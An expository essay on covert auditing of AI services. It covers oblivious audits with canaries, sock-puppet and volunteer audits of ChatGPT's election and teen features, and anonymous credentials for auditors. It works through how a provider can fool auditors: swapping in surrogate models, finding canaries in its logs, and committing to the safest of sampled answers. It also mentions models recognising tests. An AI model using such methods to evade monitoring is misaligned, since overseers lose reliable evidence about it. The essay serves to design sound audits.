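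Retrieval takes little time. In the paper's measurements, reading from a 128 KiB table, far larger than 2,000 yes-or-no answers need, took about a millisecond, and reading from an 8 GiB table took 3.6 seconds. Running the model on 2,000 cases instead of 400 probably adds more computation than the retrieval does.

### How many answers the provider has to change

In the earlier example of an ordinary audit with 400 cases, changing two answers guaranteed that a provider one percentage point over the limit would pass.

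In the oblivious audit, the provider has to narrow the gap across the whole candidate set. It also needs a safety margin, because the auditor's random sample may show a larger gap than the set as a whole. Let *d* and ε again be the true gap and the largest gap that passes, *N*<sub>min</sub> the size of the smaller group among the candidates and *n*<sub>min</sub> its size in the sample. According to the paper's main theorem, a provider that accepts a risk δ of failing can pass by changing

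*m* = ⌈(|*d*| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / *n*<sub>min</sub>)) × *N*<sub>min</sub>⌉

answers. With 1,000 candidates and 200 sampled cases in each group, and a 5 per cent risk of failing, the square root is about 0.209. The provider changes (0.01 + 0.209) × 1,000 answers, or 220 after rounding up from the unrounded figures.

The auditor hopes to catch these changes with canaries. If it uses five, and each again has an 80 per cent chance of going unrecognised, the chance of detection rises from about 2 per cent in the ordinary audit to about 37 per cent. The 80 per cent is the paper's assumption, and nobody has measured it for a real provider.

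The theorem does not fully establish this improvement. It gives a number of changes that is sufficient to pass, but does not prove that a provider making fewer changes will fail. Godinot and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the protocol forces a cheating provider to change many more answers.

A provider that accepts roughly even odds only has to bring the gap down to the limit, which takes 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 changes. Ten in 2,000 is the same share as two in 400, so the canaries are no more likely to catch the provider than in an ordinary audit.

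Even a provider that wants a 95 per cent chance of passing needs far fewer than 220 changes. If about half of each group gets a yes, the case with the most chance variation, the sampled gap has a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points, so a margin of 1.645 standard deviations, or 7.4 points, is enough. The paper's appendix also has a tighter version of the theorem, which accounts for the auditor sampling a sizeable part of a limited set.

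| Provider's aim | Answers changed | Chance that 5 canaries catch it | Chance that 50 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain pass, ordinary audit | 2 of 400 | 2% | 18% |
| About even odds, oblivious audit | 10 of 2,000 | 2% | 18% |
| 95% chance, normal approximation | 84 of 2,000 | 16% | 82% |
| 95% chance, tighter theorem | 198 of 2,000 | 34% | 98% |
| 95% chance, main theorem | 220 of 2,000 | 37% | 99% |

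The figure of 220 also depends on a very lenient limit. The provider has to push the gap about 21 points below the limit, which is possible only if the limit is at least 21 points. If the limit is five points and the true gap is six, the provider gains nothing by making more than the 60 changes that erase the gap. Five canaries would detect those changes 11 per cent of the time. A sample of 400 is also too small for a five-point limit, since even a model that treated both groups equally would fail about a quarter of the time.

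A provider that cheats in an oblivious audit still can't be certain of passing. If the provider in the example changed nothing, it would pass by luck about 41 per cent of the time. Ten changes raise that to roughly 50 per cent in an oblivious audit, whereas two changes raise it to 100 per cent in an ordinary one.

### Results on three datasets

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to models trained on three datasets: credit card customers, the COMPAS criminal defendants, and HateDay, a set of Twitter posts labelled for hate speech. They compared groups defined by attributes such as gender, race or language, which gave seven test cases. In each, the provider hides half of its gap, aiming for an 80 per cent chance of passing, and the auditor reads half of the candidate answers. The table shows three of these cases, with 50 canaries.

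| Dataset and attribute | True gap | Changes, ordinary → oblivious | Chance of detection, ordinary → oblivious |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 39 → 156 | 68% → 90% |
| Credit cards, gender | 0.028 | 38 → 152 | 20% → 36% |
| HateDay, language | 0.008 | 7 → 26 | 1.5% → 2.8% |

The protocol roughly doubled the chance of detection in most cases, but the doubling follows from an assumption in the calculation. In all seven cases the limit is smaller than the theorem's safety margin, so the provider cannot reach the theorem's target. The calculation then assumes that the provider erases the entire gap. In the ordinary audit the provider erases only half, so this assumption doubles the share of changed answers. A provider that instead cut the gap to the limit and accepted the remaining risk would be no easier to catch than in the ordinary audit.

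In HateDay, the smaller group makes up only 8 per cent of the 36,450 candidates, so 26 changes are enough to erase the gap, and 50 canaries will almost always miss them. The auditor would need about 1,200 canaries for an even chance of detection. Missing this gap may do little harm, because it is less than one percentage point. But a larger gap against a small group would also take comparatively few changes to hide, and small minorities are often the people a fairness audit is meant to protect. Godinot and colleagues recommend choosing candidates and samples so that small groups are well represented.

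### Answering the whole list with a surrogate

The digest proves that the provider did not change its answers after committing to them, but not that the answers came from the model customers use. A provider can run a surrogate on all 2,000 applications and commit to its answers, and private information retrieval will deliver them unchanged.

Only the canaries can expose this, and only if the auditor got the production answers to them by a route the provider does not control. If a surrogate disagrees with the customers' model on a tenth of the candidates, five canaries detect it 34 per cent of the time and 50 detect it 98 per cent of the time, again assuming that four in five canaries go unrecognised.

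The paper suggests that auditors could also get canary answers by paying people to label the cases. These labels give the correct answer, which may differ from the production model's. The HateDay model was right about 95 per cent of the time, so an honest provider using it would get at least one of 50 perfectly labelled canaries wrong in 92 per cent of audits. A dishonest provider using a more accurate surrogate would get fewer wrong, so human labels would tend to clear it and incriminate the honest provider.

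Querying the public service beforehand gives the auditor the right kind of answer, but the provider may be able to identify the canaries. It receives the full candidate list before it answers, and it can search its logs for earlier requests that match. If 50 of the 2,000 applications passed through one customer account last month, those are probably the canaries, and the provider can answer them honestly while falsifying the rest. If the auditor instead queries the service after the provider has committed to its answers, the provider can watch for incoming questions that are on the list and repeat the committed answers.

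An auditor that hides the questions therefore still needs to hide who collected the canaries. Spreading the collection over many accounts and using requests that the provider cannot link to one another would help. Drawing the candidate set from real customers' cases would also help, because many entries would then match the logs for reasons unrelated to the audit.

### Extending the method to generated text

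The theorem covers yes-or-no decisions, but Godinot and colleagues argue that it can be adapted to any measure that a single changed answer can shift only by a limited amount. The share of dangerous answers from a chatbot qualifies, since changing one of 400 answers moves it by a quarter of a percentage point. The length of the answers is not a major obstacle, because 2,000 answers of 4 kilobytes each take up about 8 megabytes, well within the sizes the authors tested, although each answer may take several retrievals.

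Rare failures are harder to detect. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous answers to 3 per cent of 2,000 candidate prompts. The provider can replace all 60 dangerous answers and pass any sample the auditor draws. Five randomly chosen canaries would expose the replacement only 11 per cent of the time.

The auditor can do much better by choosing canaries that it knows the production model fails. If it has found five prompts that reliably draw dangerous answers from the customers' version, a provider that cleans up every failure will falsify the answers to any of the five it does not recognise. With the same 80 per cent assumption, the chance of detection rises above 99.9 per cent. If the provider replaces only 20 of the 60 failures, the chance is still 79 per cent. The auditor should leave these prompts out when it calculates the failure rate, because it did not choose them at random.

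A provider can also cheat by exploiting the randomness in a chatbot's answers. Suppose the chatbot answers a prompt dangerously one time in ten. The provider can generate three answers to each prompt and commit to the safest, which cuts the failure rate from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent if the attempts are independent. Every committed answer is a genuine output of the production model, so no single canary can prove manipulation. The auditor would have to compare failure rates over many repeated answers, as in a two-source test, and allow for innocent differences between the sources.

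The method also requires the auditor to list every question in advance, but many safety tests are conversations in which the tester chooses the next question based on a weakness in the last answer. Godinot and colleagues discuss avoiding the list through private inference, in which the auditor encrypts each question and the provider runs the model on it without being able to read it. This would require calculations on encrypted numbers at every layer of a neural network, whereas retrieving an answer from the finished table takes only one encrypted multiplication. They consider private inference too restrictive in practice, even for models much smaller than a chatbot. For now, an auditor who wants to hold a conversation with a hosted model has to let the provider read it.

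## Making audit queries look like ordinary use

If the provider will read the conversation, a covert auditor needs questions a customer might ask and an account a customer might own. Researchers developed most methods for this on search engines and social media. The methods differ mainly in who sends the query, which affects what the provider can notice and how much the auditor can conclude from a difference between two answers.

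### Four ways to collect answers

In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study to detect racial discrimination in housing. Researchers later applied it to hiring by sending employers two equivalent résumés, one under a name suggesting a white applicant and the other a Black applicant, and comparing the replies. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed auditing online platforms in a similar way and described five designs. Only the code audit needs the company's cooperation, because the company has to disclose its algorithm for auditors to read.

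| Method | What the auditor controls | What the provider can still notice | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping: a script sends queries without posing as a user | Wording, timing and number of queries | Automation and volume | Customers may get different answers |
| Sock puppets: test accounts pose as ordinary users | The same, plus the supposed user's age, interests and history | New accounts, shared addresses, similar habits | Invented users behave unlike real ones |
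| Recruited users: real people send set queries from their own accounts | Wording and timing | The same questions arriving from many accounts | Volunteers differ from other users, and from one another |
| Data donation: people hand over records of past use | Only whom to ask and what to analyse | A request for the records, if the provider supplies them | Donors choose themselves, and nothing isolates a cause |

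Sandvig and colleagues called the last design a noninvasive user audit. They had surveys in mind, but suggested that browser plug-ins would be more reliable than people's memories.

Scraping works well when everyone sees the same thing. A journalist at *The Atlantic* counted 76,897 film categories on Netflix by requesting one address after another. No subscriber browses like that, but it did not matter as long as the categories were the same for everyone. A chatbot that adapts to its users is harder to scrape, because the script collects answers that are not adapted to any real user.

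An auditor can create two sock puppet accounts that differ in one trait, such as age, and attribute any consistent difference in the answers to that trait. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes test accounts run by a language model. Each has a persona with a gender, age, city, race, education and one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center. This makes large audits cheaper, but a model told to act like a "Committed Conservative" may produce a caricature. Accounts run by the same model may also share habits that a provider could spot.

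A new test account also lacks the history that a real one accumulates. An international team studied the archives of 80 ChatGPT users, obtained by the users under European data-protection law. According to the Bulgarian news report *ChatGPT изгражда подробни психологически профили на потребителите си* (Dir.bg), the archives held 2,050 stored memories from conversations with 65 of the users. ChatGPT had created 96 per cent of these memories without an explicit request, and 52 per cent contained psychological inferences about the user. OpenAI has since changed the memory system, so the percentages may be out of date, but they suggest how much history a test account would have to imitate.

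Some auditors avoid personalisation altogether. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) recommends a clean browser, a private window and a new conversation for each prompt, without logging in if possible. This makes answers easier to compare, but they only show what a first-time visitor would see. If few customers use the service this way, the provider may also find the audit sessions easier to pick out.

### Volunteers in the 2026 midterm elections

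Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five US states with competitive Senate races. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the vote, a browser extension sent a set of political questions through the participants' accounts and recorded the answers. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes the design and preliminary results.

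Every question was asked four times from each volunteer's account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without access to the memory setting. The team compared the gap between a memory-on and a memory-off answer with the gap between two memory-off answers, which shows how much answers vary by chance.

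Memory added 0.12 standard deviations to the gap, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. It also moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. These effects are small, but they would appear as disagreement in a two-source audit that compared volunteers' answers with those from an endpoint without memory. Switching memory off does not remove every personal influence, because the model often still receives the user's full name, approximate location and usage data.

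OpenAI would have had trouble identifying these accounts in advance, since they belonged to real customers with real histories. The questions were easier to recognise, because political scientists had written them and every account sent the same wording four times within four days. A provider could have found the whole group by searching its logs for repeated text, and then corrected its answers to those questions for everyone.

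Automated querying through an API is cheaper, but it gives the provider an easy objection. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a non-profit that studies democracy, put voters' questions to seven chatbots, partly through APIs. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9 per cent of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active in the API. IFPG said it had compared the API with the ordinary chatbot interface and found similar results, but the comparison was internal, so outsiders cannot check it. An auditor who plans to use an API would benefit from running and publishing such a comparison first.

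### Answers that change for innocent reasons

CITP repeated its audit between 11 and 14 November with 167 users from the same states. It had not yet published its first results, so OpenAI could not have learned of the study from them. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice before the election and in 34 of 616 afterwards, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026). ChatGPT had also stopped citing Democracy Works, a non-profit source of official voting information, which it had cited in 78 per cent of its pre-election answers to such requests.

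An auditor could wrongly conclude from this that the provider relaxed once the scrutiny had passed. The team offers two simpler explanations. ChatGPT may have followed a rule that applied only to an upcoming vote, or it may have responded to the wording, because the volunteers now asked whom they "should have" voted for. The audit cannot separate the two. A general change in the model's politics is less likely, because the average slant of its answers to a repeated set of news questions barely moved, from −0.93 to −0.92.

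News can change an AI tool's answers without any change to the model. NewsGuard, which tracks disinformation, found Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeating a fabricated allegation against a Senate candidate. The news agency AFP tested the tools after fact-checkers had debunked the claim, and they cited the fact-checkers (*Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*). Google said its systems had quickly picked up the latest reporting. Providers also update models without announcing it, so a model can change while its name stays the same, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out.

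A delay between the two halves of a comparison causes a similar problem. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) used a sock puppet to record a TikTok feed between July and November 2024, but queried TikTok's research API between March and June 2025. Some of the videos missing from the API had therefore probably disappeared in the meantime.

Asking both sources at the same moment removes these errors, but the provider's own experiments can still cause differences. Companies often try a new version on a random group of users. If 10 per cent of accounts get the new version, a disclosed account and a single covert one will be in different groups 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). The auditor would then see a real difference that had nothing to do with the audit. Spreading the questions over many accounts helps, because such experiments then affect only some of the answers.

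### Adults posing as teenagers

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections for users under 18, on 18 August 2026. It alerts a parent with a linked account when a teenager's conversation suggests danger. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, tested it with accounts on which adults posed as 13- to 17-year-olds. Using teenage volunteers would have been hard to justify, since ethics boards are unlikely to let researchers ask children to discuss suicide with a chatbot.

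Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, some before the launch and some after it. On new accounts, they talked with ChatGPT about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for 15 minutes, then 30, then an hour, and no parent received an alert. IPM's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that more than a dozen such accounts produced no alerts, and that ChatGPT failed to refer the user to help in over a quarter of the cases where testers thought it should have.

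NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI had "serious concerns" about the method. After the tests, OpenAI told Common Sense that alerts begin only three hours after a parent links the accounts. Common Sense conceded that some of its accounts were still within that window but said others were not, and it stood by its findings.

Four alerts did arrive during the wider testing. Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think* reports that they came from much older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Alerts may therefore depend on a user's history, which would make new test accounts a poor guide to how the system treats established users. To test this, the auditor could link all the accounts well in advance, give a random half of them a longer history, and then hold the same conversation on each.

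OpenAI's objection matters less for new users. A teenager who signs up and is in crisis an hour later triggers no alert either, and the parent may not know about the delay. The test is good evidence that the feature failed in that situation, but weaker evidence of how often it fails among teenagers who have used ChatGPT for months.

The test was only partly covert. Before it began, the institute asked OpenAI to confirm that the new features were fully launched, according to Daily Sabah's *ChatGPT for Teens deemed ‘unacceptable risk’ to children*. OpenAI could therefore have expected a test, though the request did not identify which accounts to watch. The institute also discloses that it receives money from the OpenAI Foundation and other industry sources.

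A provider that finds a fake teenager's account cannot assume that it belongs to an auditor. Meta's contractors reportedly used such accounts to try high-risk prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI (Ticong, 2026, *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*).

### Why test questions read like tests

A benchmark question usually stands alone, includes everything the model needs and has an answer that a program can mark. Real users rarely write like that. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), a voter in West Virginia spends hours talking through his ballot with ChatGPT. One of his messages reads, "Immigrants/refugees is an interesting one because I am left on that issue." It contains no question and makes sense only after the earlier messages. CITP's volunteers, by contrast, asked where "the Senate candidates in Ohio" stood on corporate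 corruption.

The number of questions can look just as artificial, because a voter needs only one voter guide, while an auditor may request thousands to get a reliable error rate. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reports that the *Washington Post* examined 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots and found that they failed to identify the congressional district for an exact address 48 per cent of the time.

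Artificial questions can also miss behaviour that real ones bring out, even if the provider does not recognise them as artificial. Researchers at Yale University let about 2,500 regular chatbot users ask four systems about the election in their own way. Once users had explained their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79 per cent of the conversations in which they asked for a choice, according to *دراسة أميركية*, a report in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Before the vote, CITP's set questions had produced a recommendation in well under 1 per cent of answers. The studies may have counted recommendations differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But NPR saw the same pattern when it tested five chatbots with three invented voters. All five refused to recommend candidates at first, and four produced lists after two or three messages.

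Auditors can build more realistic questions from donated conversations. They would remove personal details, keep the fragments, misspellings and changes of subject, and otherwise alter only what the test requires. Donors must consent to this use, because a message can identify its writer even without a name. Published collections of real conversations are easier to obtain, but the provider can check queries against them, as it can with a benchmark.

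An auditor can also test whether its questions pass as ordinary use before sending them, by mixing them with real ones and asking people or a classifier to pick them out. If the guesses are no better than chance, a casual reader probably won't spot the questions. The provider still might, because it has far more real conversations to compare against and can also see the account. There is no direct evidence on how often providers recognise realistic audit questions. The closest is research on evaluation awareness, which measures how well models, rather than providers, recognise tests.

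### Consent, terms of service and the law

Scientists normally tell people that they are taking part in a study. An audit for discrimination would fail if its subjects knew about it, so researchers have generally accepted deception where the question is important enough, as Sandvig and colleagues explain. They give a counterexample from 2001, when a Columbia University professor studying customer service wrote to New York restaurants, falsely claiming that their food had poisoned him. The dean called it "an egregious error in judgment", and restaurant owners sued.

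Deceiving an AI company uses up little more than its computing time, unless its staff have to respond to an invented emergency. Recruited users and data donors take on more of the risk, because the audit uses their accounts and private conversations. In the CITP audit, volunteers read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part. That protects them, but it can also remove the most personal answers from a study of personalisation.

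Terms of service often forbid automated queries and false accounts. In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues feared prosecution under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which bans unauthorised access to computers, and one of them had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal. They favoured recruiting users because they thought a paid human tester was safer than a program doing the same thing. The risk eased in 2020, when a federal court in Washington, D.C., ruling in a case that Sandvig and other researchers had brought, held that breaking a website's terms is not by itself a crime under the Act. In 2021, the Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*.

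A provider can still sue for breach of contract or close the account. A ban interrupts the measurements, and a volunteer may lose years of saved conversations, but the auditor at least learns that something exposed the account. A provider that wanted to deceive the auditor would leave the account open and serve it a surrogate model.

Many researchers therefore want a safe harbour, a promise that a provider will not sue or ban people who test its systems in good faith. Speakers called for such protections at an October 2024 workshop organised by Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the non-profit Humane Intelligence, according to CITP's blog, then called Freedom to Tinker. Software security already has legal protections and established ways to report flaws. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind told the workshop that his process for reporting AI flaws was just to write a paper and put it online.

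If a safe harbour requires researchers to register their accounts beforehand, the provider gets a list of auditors and the audit is no longer covert. Assessing researchers' conduct afterwards avoids this, but they have to begin without knowing for certain that they will be protected. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wants regulators to be able to penalise platforms that actively disrupt independent audits. That would not require registration either, but a regulator would have to show that the platform closed an account because of the audit and not for an ordinary breach of its terms.

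### When the provider checks who the customer is

Some services now require proof of identity. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which requires people to verify who they are before using its models for riskier security work. The check has a good purpose, since the same abilities help defenders and attackers. But an auditor who gives its real name reveals itself to the provider. Giving a false name breaks the rules and possibly the law, unless the auditor is an authority with a legal right to use a cover identity.

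An independent auditor could instead ask approved customers to run its questions, if their terms allow it. These would be real users with a legitimate reason for access. But there may be few of them, and the provider knows each one's name and field of work. If only five approved customers work on power grid security, a sudden series of questions about power grids narrows the provider's search to those five.

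If no approved customer is willing or permitted to help, an independent auditor has no legitimate way to test the restricted tier covertly. It can still test the public version, but that will not show how the restricted model behaves, because the public version refuses many of the requests that the restricted one is meant to answer.

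## Anonymous credentials for auditors

When a provider checks identity, an independent auditor must either name itself or stay out of the restricted tier. An anonymous credential avoids this choice by proving that its holder has a right to special access without revealing who the holder is. In the best designs, requests are also unlinkable, meaning the provider cannot connect them to one another or to the person who received the credential. The provider knows only that a request came from someone in the anonymity set, the group of all users who could have sent it.

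### Signing a number without seeing it

The cryptographer David Chaum introduced the basic tool, the blind signature, in *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (1983). With an ordinary digital signature, the signer signs a message with a secret number, and anyone can check the signature with a published number. A blind signature works the same way, except that the signer cannot read the message.

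Suppose an accreditation body issues tokens to auditors. It publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. Each calculation below ends by dividing by 33 and keeping only the remainder.

1. The auditor picks a random serial number, 5, and a random blinding factor, 2. It calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends the 7 to the issuer.
2. The issuer checks the auditor's identity and raises 7 to its secret power. 7⁷ is 823,543, which leaves 28. It sends back the 28.
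3. The auditor removes the blinding. Multiplying by 17 undoes multiplying by 2, since 2 × 17 = 34, which leaves 1. So 28 × 17 = 476, which leaves 14. The token is the pair (5, 14).
4. Later, the auditor shows the provider the token. The provider calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5. This matches the serial number, so the signature is genuine. The provider records the 5 and will not accept it again.

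For a serial number *m*, blinding factor *k*, public power *e* and secret power *d*, the issuer returns (*m* *k*<sup>*e*</sup>)<sup>*d*</sup> = *m*<sup>*d*</sup> *k*. Dividing by *k* leaves the signature *m*<sup>*d*</sup>.

The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, so it cannot recognise the token (5, 14) even if the provider shows it. An auditor with serial number 13 and blinding factor 4 would also have sent 7, because 13 × 4³ = 832, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33. Real systems replace 33 with a number of about 600 digits and scramble the serial number first. Without the scrambling, a holder could multiply two tokens to forge a third.

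The serial number prevents copying. Cryptography Engineering's *Anonymous credentials an illustrated primer* (2026) explains that without it, a thief could make endless copies of one stolen token, and the website could not notice because all holders look alike.

### Proving an attribute

A blind-signed token proves only that the issuer approved the holder. If a provider wants to admit only biosecurity specialists, the issuer can instead sign a document that lists the holder's employer and field and the document's expiry date. The holder keeps the document and sends the provider a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the holder has a validly signed document meeting the provider's conditions without revealing anything else in it. The provider learns that the holder's field is biosecurity and that the document has not expired, but does not learn who the employer is.

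A holder can use one credential for many proofs that the provider cannot link to one another, whereas a blind-signed token works only once. But each condition the holder proves makes the anonymity set smaller. If 1,000 people hold the credential and 30 of them work on biosecurity, a holder who proves that they work on biosecurity can be any of only 30 people.

### Privacy Pass

Blind-signed tokens are already widely used through Privacy Pass, a protocol that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in June 2024. Its three documents describe the architecture (RFC 9576), how a user presents a token to a website (RFC 9577), and how an issuer creates one (RFC 9578). Cloudflare, Apple, Google and the Brave browser use the protocol, mostly to let people skip tests that check whether they are human, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Anonymous credentials an illustrated primer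 part 2* (2026).

*The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) separates the attester, which checks the user, from the issuer, which signs the token, and the website, which accepts it. For an audit, an accreditation body could be both attester and issuer, with the AI provider in the website's place. If the provider filled all three roles, it could try to identify an auditor by comparing when it signed a token for a named auditor with when a token arrived. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise against identity-based checks when one company fills every role. Auditors can make the times harder to match by collecting tokens well in advance.

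IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols* defines one kind of token that anyone can check with the issuer's public key and another that can only be checked with the issuer's secret key. An accreditation body would need to issue the first kind, because a provider that held the secret key could make its own tokens.

The simplest rate limit is a fixed number of tokens. Apple gives its users limited batches that it renews, according to Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026). Newer designs build the limit into a single credential. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun and Wood, 2026) specifies one that a holder can present up to a fixed number of times without making the uses linkable. Neither method stops holders from pooling their allowances, so ten colleagues with 100 tokens each could give one person 1,000.

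The issuer of Privacy Pass tokens can make them expire by changing its signing key every month and telling providers to reject tokens signed with the old key. Having the holder write a date into the token before it is signed is not enough, even if providers reject old dates, because the issuer signs the token without seeing its contents and the holder could have written next year's date.

An issuer cannot cancel one person's tokens because it does not know their serial numbers. It can refuse to issue that person more, or retire the key, which cancels everyone's tokens. If it hands out 200 tokens a month, an auditor it expels can still send up to 200 queries before the key changes.

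### Anonymous access to AI services

Several recent projects apply these tools to AI. The Open Anonymity Project, run by doctoral students Ken Liu and Erik Chi, offers what they call "unlinkable inference" (Brave's *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*). LLM-Tor, a small open-source service, sells credits and blind-signs tokens. The user redeems the tokens over Tor, a network that hides the user's IP address, and LLM-Tor forwards the question to the AI provider.

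Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, propose that providers accept anonymous payment directly. A user could deposit $100 in digital currency and make 500 queries, each with a numbered ticket. To stop anyone from using a ticket twice, each request includes a point on a straight line,

*y* = *k* + *a* *x*,

where *k* is the user's secret key, *a* is a number fixed by the ticket and *x* depends on the message. One point reveals nothing about *k*, because lines with any value of *k* pass through it. Two different messages on one ticket give two points, and two points determine the line. From (2, 13) and (5, 22), the provider finds *a* = 9/3 = 3 and *k* = 13 − 6 = 7. It can then take the deposit.

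Small mistakes can break such a system. In a later version of the proposal, each request carried an encrypted balance that the server had signed during the previous request. A reader showed by simulation that the server could use these balances to link a user's requests, and Crapis added a step that disguises the balance each time.

All of these projects are for customers who want privacy. No published scheme appears to issue anonymous credentials to auditors of AI services. An auditor could use these projects as a customer, but would get only a customer's access.

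### When only auditors hold the credential

Suppose a regulator accredits 50 auditors and persuades a provider to give anyone with the regulator's token access to a less filtered model. The provider cannot tell which of the 50 is making a request, but it knows that every request with that token is an audit, so it can send them all to a surrogate model.

Ordinary holders therefore have to share the credential. Let *a* be the share of credentialed requests that are audits, and suppose that an auditor is *L* times as likely as another holder to send a query of a certain kind. When the provider sees such a query, the probability that it belongs to an audit is

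P(audit | query) = *a* *L* / (*a* *L* + 1 − *a*).

If 1 per cent of requests are audits and *L* is 50, this is 0.5/1.49, or about 34 per cent. If only auditors hold the credential, *a* is 1 and the probability is 100 per cent even before the provider reads the request.

A provider may not need to be more than 34 per cent sure that a query comes from an auditor before serving the surrogate. For example, if half of audit queries look like benchmark questions, compared with 1 per cent of other queries, *L* is again 50. The provider could then serve the surrogate whenever a query looks like a benchmark question.

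| Audits among credentialed requests | Provider's estimate for a benchmark-like query | Audit queries that get the surrogate | Other queries that get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 34% | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 50% | 1% |

A crowd a hundred times larger sharply lowers the provider's estimate, but an automatic rule still catches half the audit queries, and the provider has to give a better model to only 1 per cent of customers. The larger crowd helps more when the provider's response is expensive. If staff read every benchmark-like query, they would read about three for each audit query with the smaller crowd and about 200 with the larger one. To defeat the automatic rule, the auditor has to lower *L* by making its questions look more like those of other customers.

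Unlinkability prevents the provider from combining weak clues about who is an auditor. Suppose an auditor is only twice as likely as an ordinary user to send each of ten queries, and the clues are independent. If all ten queries come from one account, they multiply the odds that it belongs to an auditor by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which raises a 1 per cent suspicion to 91 per cent. If the provider cannot link the queries, its suspicion of each one rises only to 2 per cent.

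### Which privileges customers can share

Providers could offer higher usage limits, the probabilities of each output word, or fine-tuning to many paying customers. Auditors who need only these features can hide among those customers. Providers can also relax safeguards for vetted defenders doing security work, as in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, but that group is smaller and divides further by speciality.

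A provider cannot responsibly give many customers a model with all its safeguards removed, because each new holder could misuse it or lose control of their access. Sharing weights is riskier still, since anyone who copies them can run the model indefinitely, even after their access token expires. Auditors also usually have to identify themselves to see weights or internal logs, or to interview staff. Anonymous credentials could therefore allow covert testing of some restricted services, but not with the deepest access that embedded evaluators get.

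The provider can also tell auditors from customers by signature alone if a regulator signs the auditors' tokens and the provider signs its customers'. To prevent this, one body could issue all the tokens, or the issuers could adopt a design such as the one-time token by Li, Su and colleagues (2026), which hides which issuer in a group signed it.

### Resellers and shared traffic

An auditor can also buy access through a company that resells the provider's model, such as a cloud platform. If the reseller forwards requests under its own account, the auditor is hidden among the reseller's customers without any special cryptography. But the auditor must trust the reseller not to pass on customer details, and a reseller used mainly by researchers would offer little cover.

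It also becomes harder to know who is responsible for a bad answer. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) cites an audit of "shadow" APIs, third-party services that claim to offer official models, in which 45.83 per cent of checks on the model's identity failed. The figure is weak evidence about authorised cloud platforms, but an auditor who buys from an unofficial reseller could easily blame the provider for a model that the reseller substituted.

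Even an honest reseller cannot hide the text of the questions from the provider. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a provider could match anonymous conversations to customers whose earlier conversations it had on file. The researchers used real conversations from SWE-Chat, in which developers work with coding agents, and WildChat, which covers general use. They converted each conversation into a list of numbers representing its content, then looked for the known conversation closest to each anonymous one.

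With recent records, the attack correctly identified at least one conversation for 50 to 75 per cent of the known SWE-Chat users, and for up to about 10 per cent of those in WildChat. Random guessing identified at most 5 per cent of users in SWE-Chat and 1 per cent in WildChat. The threshold was set so that the attack wrongly matched at most 10 per cent of users who were not in the records. The SWE-Chat test included only about 30 users. Tools that rewrote the text to disguise its style did little to prevent identification, since a single recognisable conversation could still identify the user.

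Pham and colleagues also grouped anonymous conversations by author much better than chance, without knowing who had written them. A provider could do the same with an auditor's requests and recover some of the links between them that the credential had removed. The study did not include auditors, whose conversations might be easier to group because they repeat and vary their questions. An auditor that also has a disclosed account should have the covert questions written by people who have not written for that account, so that the provider has no sample of their writing.

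*Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) describes sending requests through a mix network, a chain of relays that uses layered encryption and dummy messages so that no single server can link an input to its final output. This would hide an auditor's network address, which a credential leaves exposed. But a provider that receives few other requests from such a network may suspect that a request sent through it comes from an auditor.

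### A different key for each holder

An issuer can track token holders without breaking the blind signature if it signs each holder's tokens with a different key. The provider then identifies the sender by checking which key verifies the token. The issuer can also use one key for a whole group, so a provider that only wants to recognise audits needs just two keys, one for auditors and one for everyone else.

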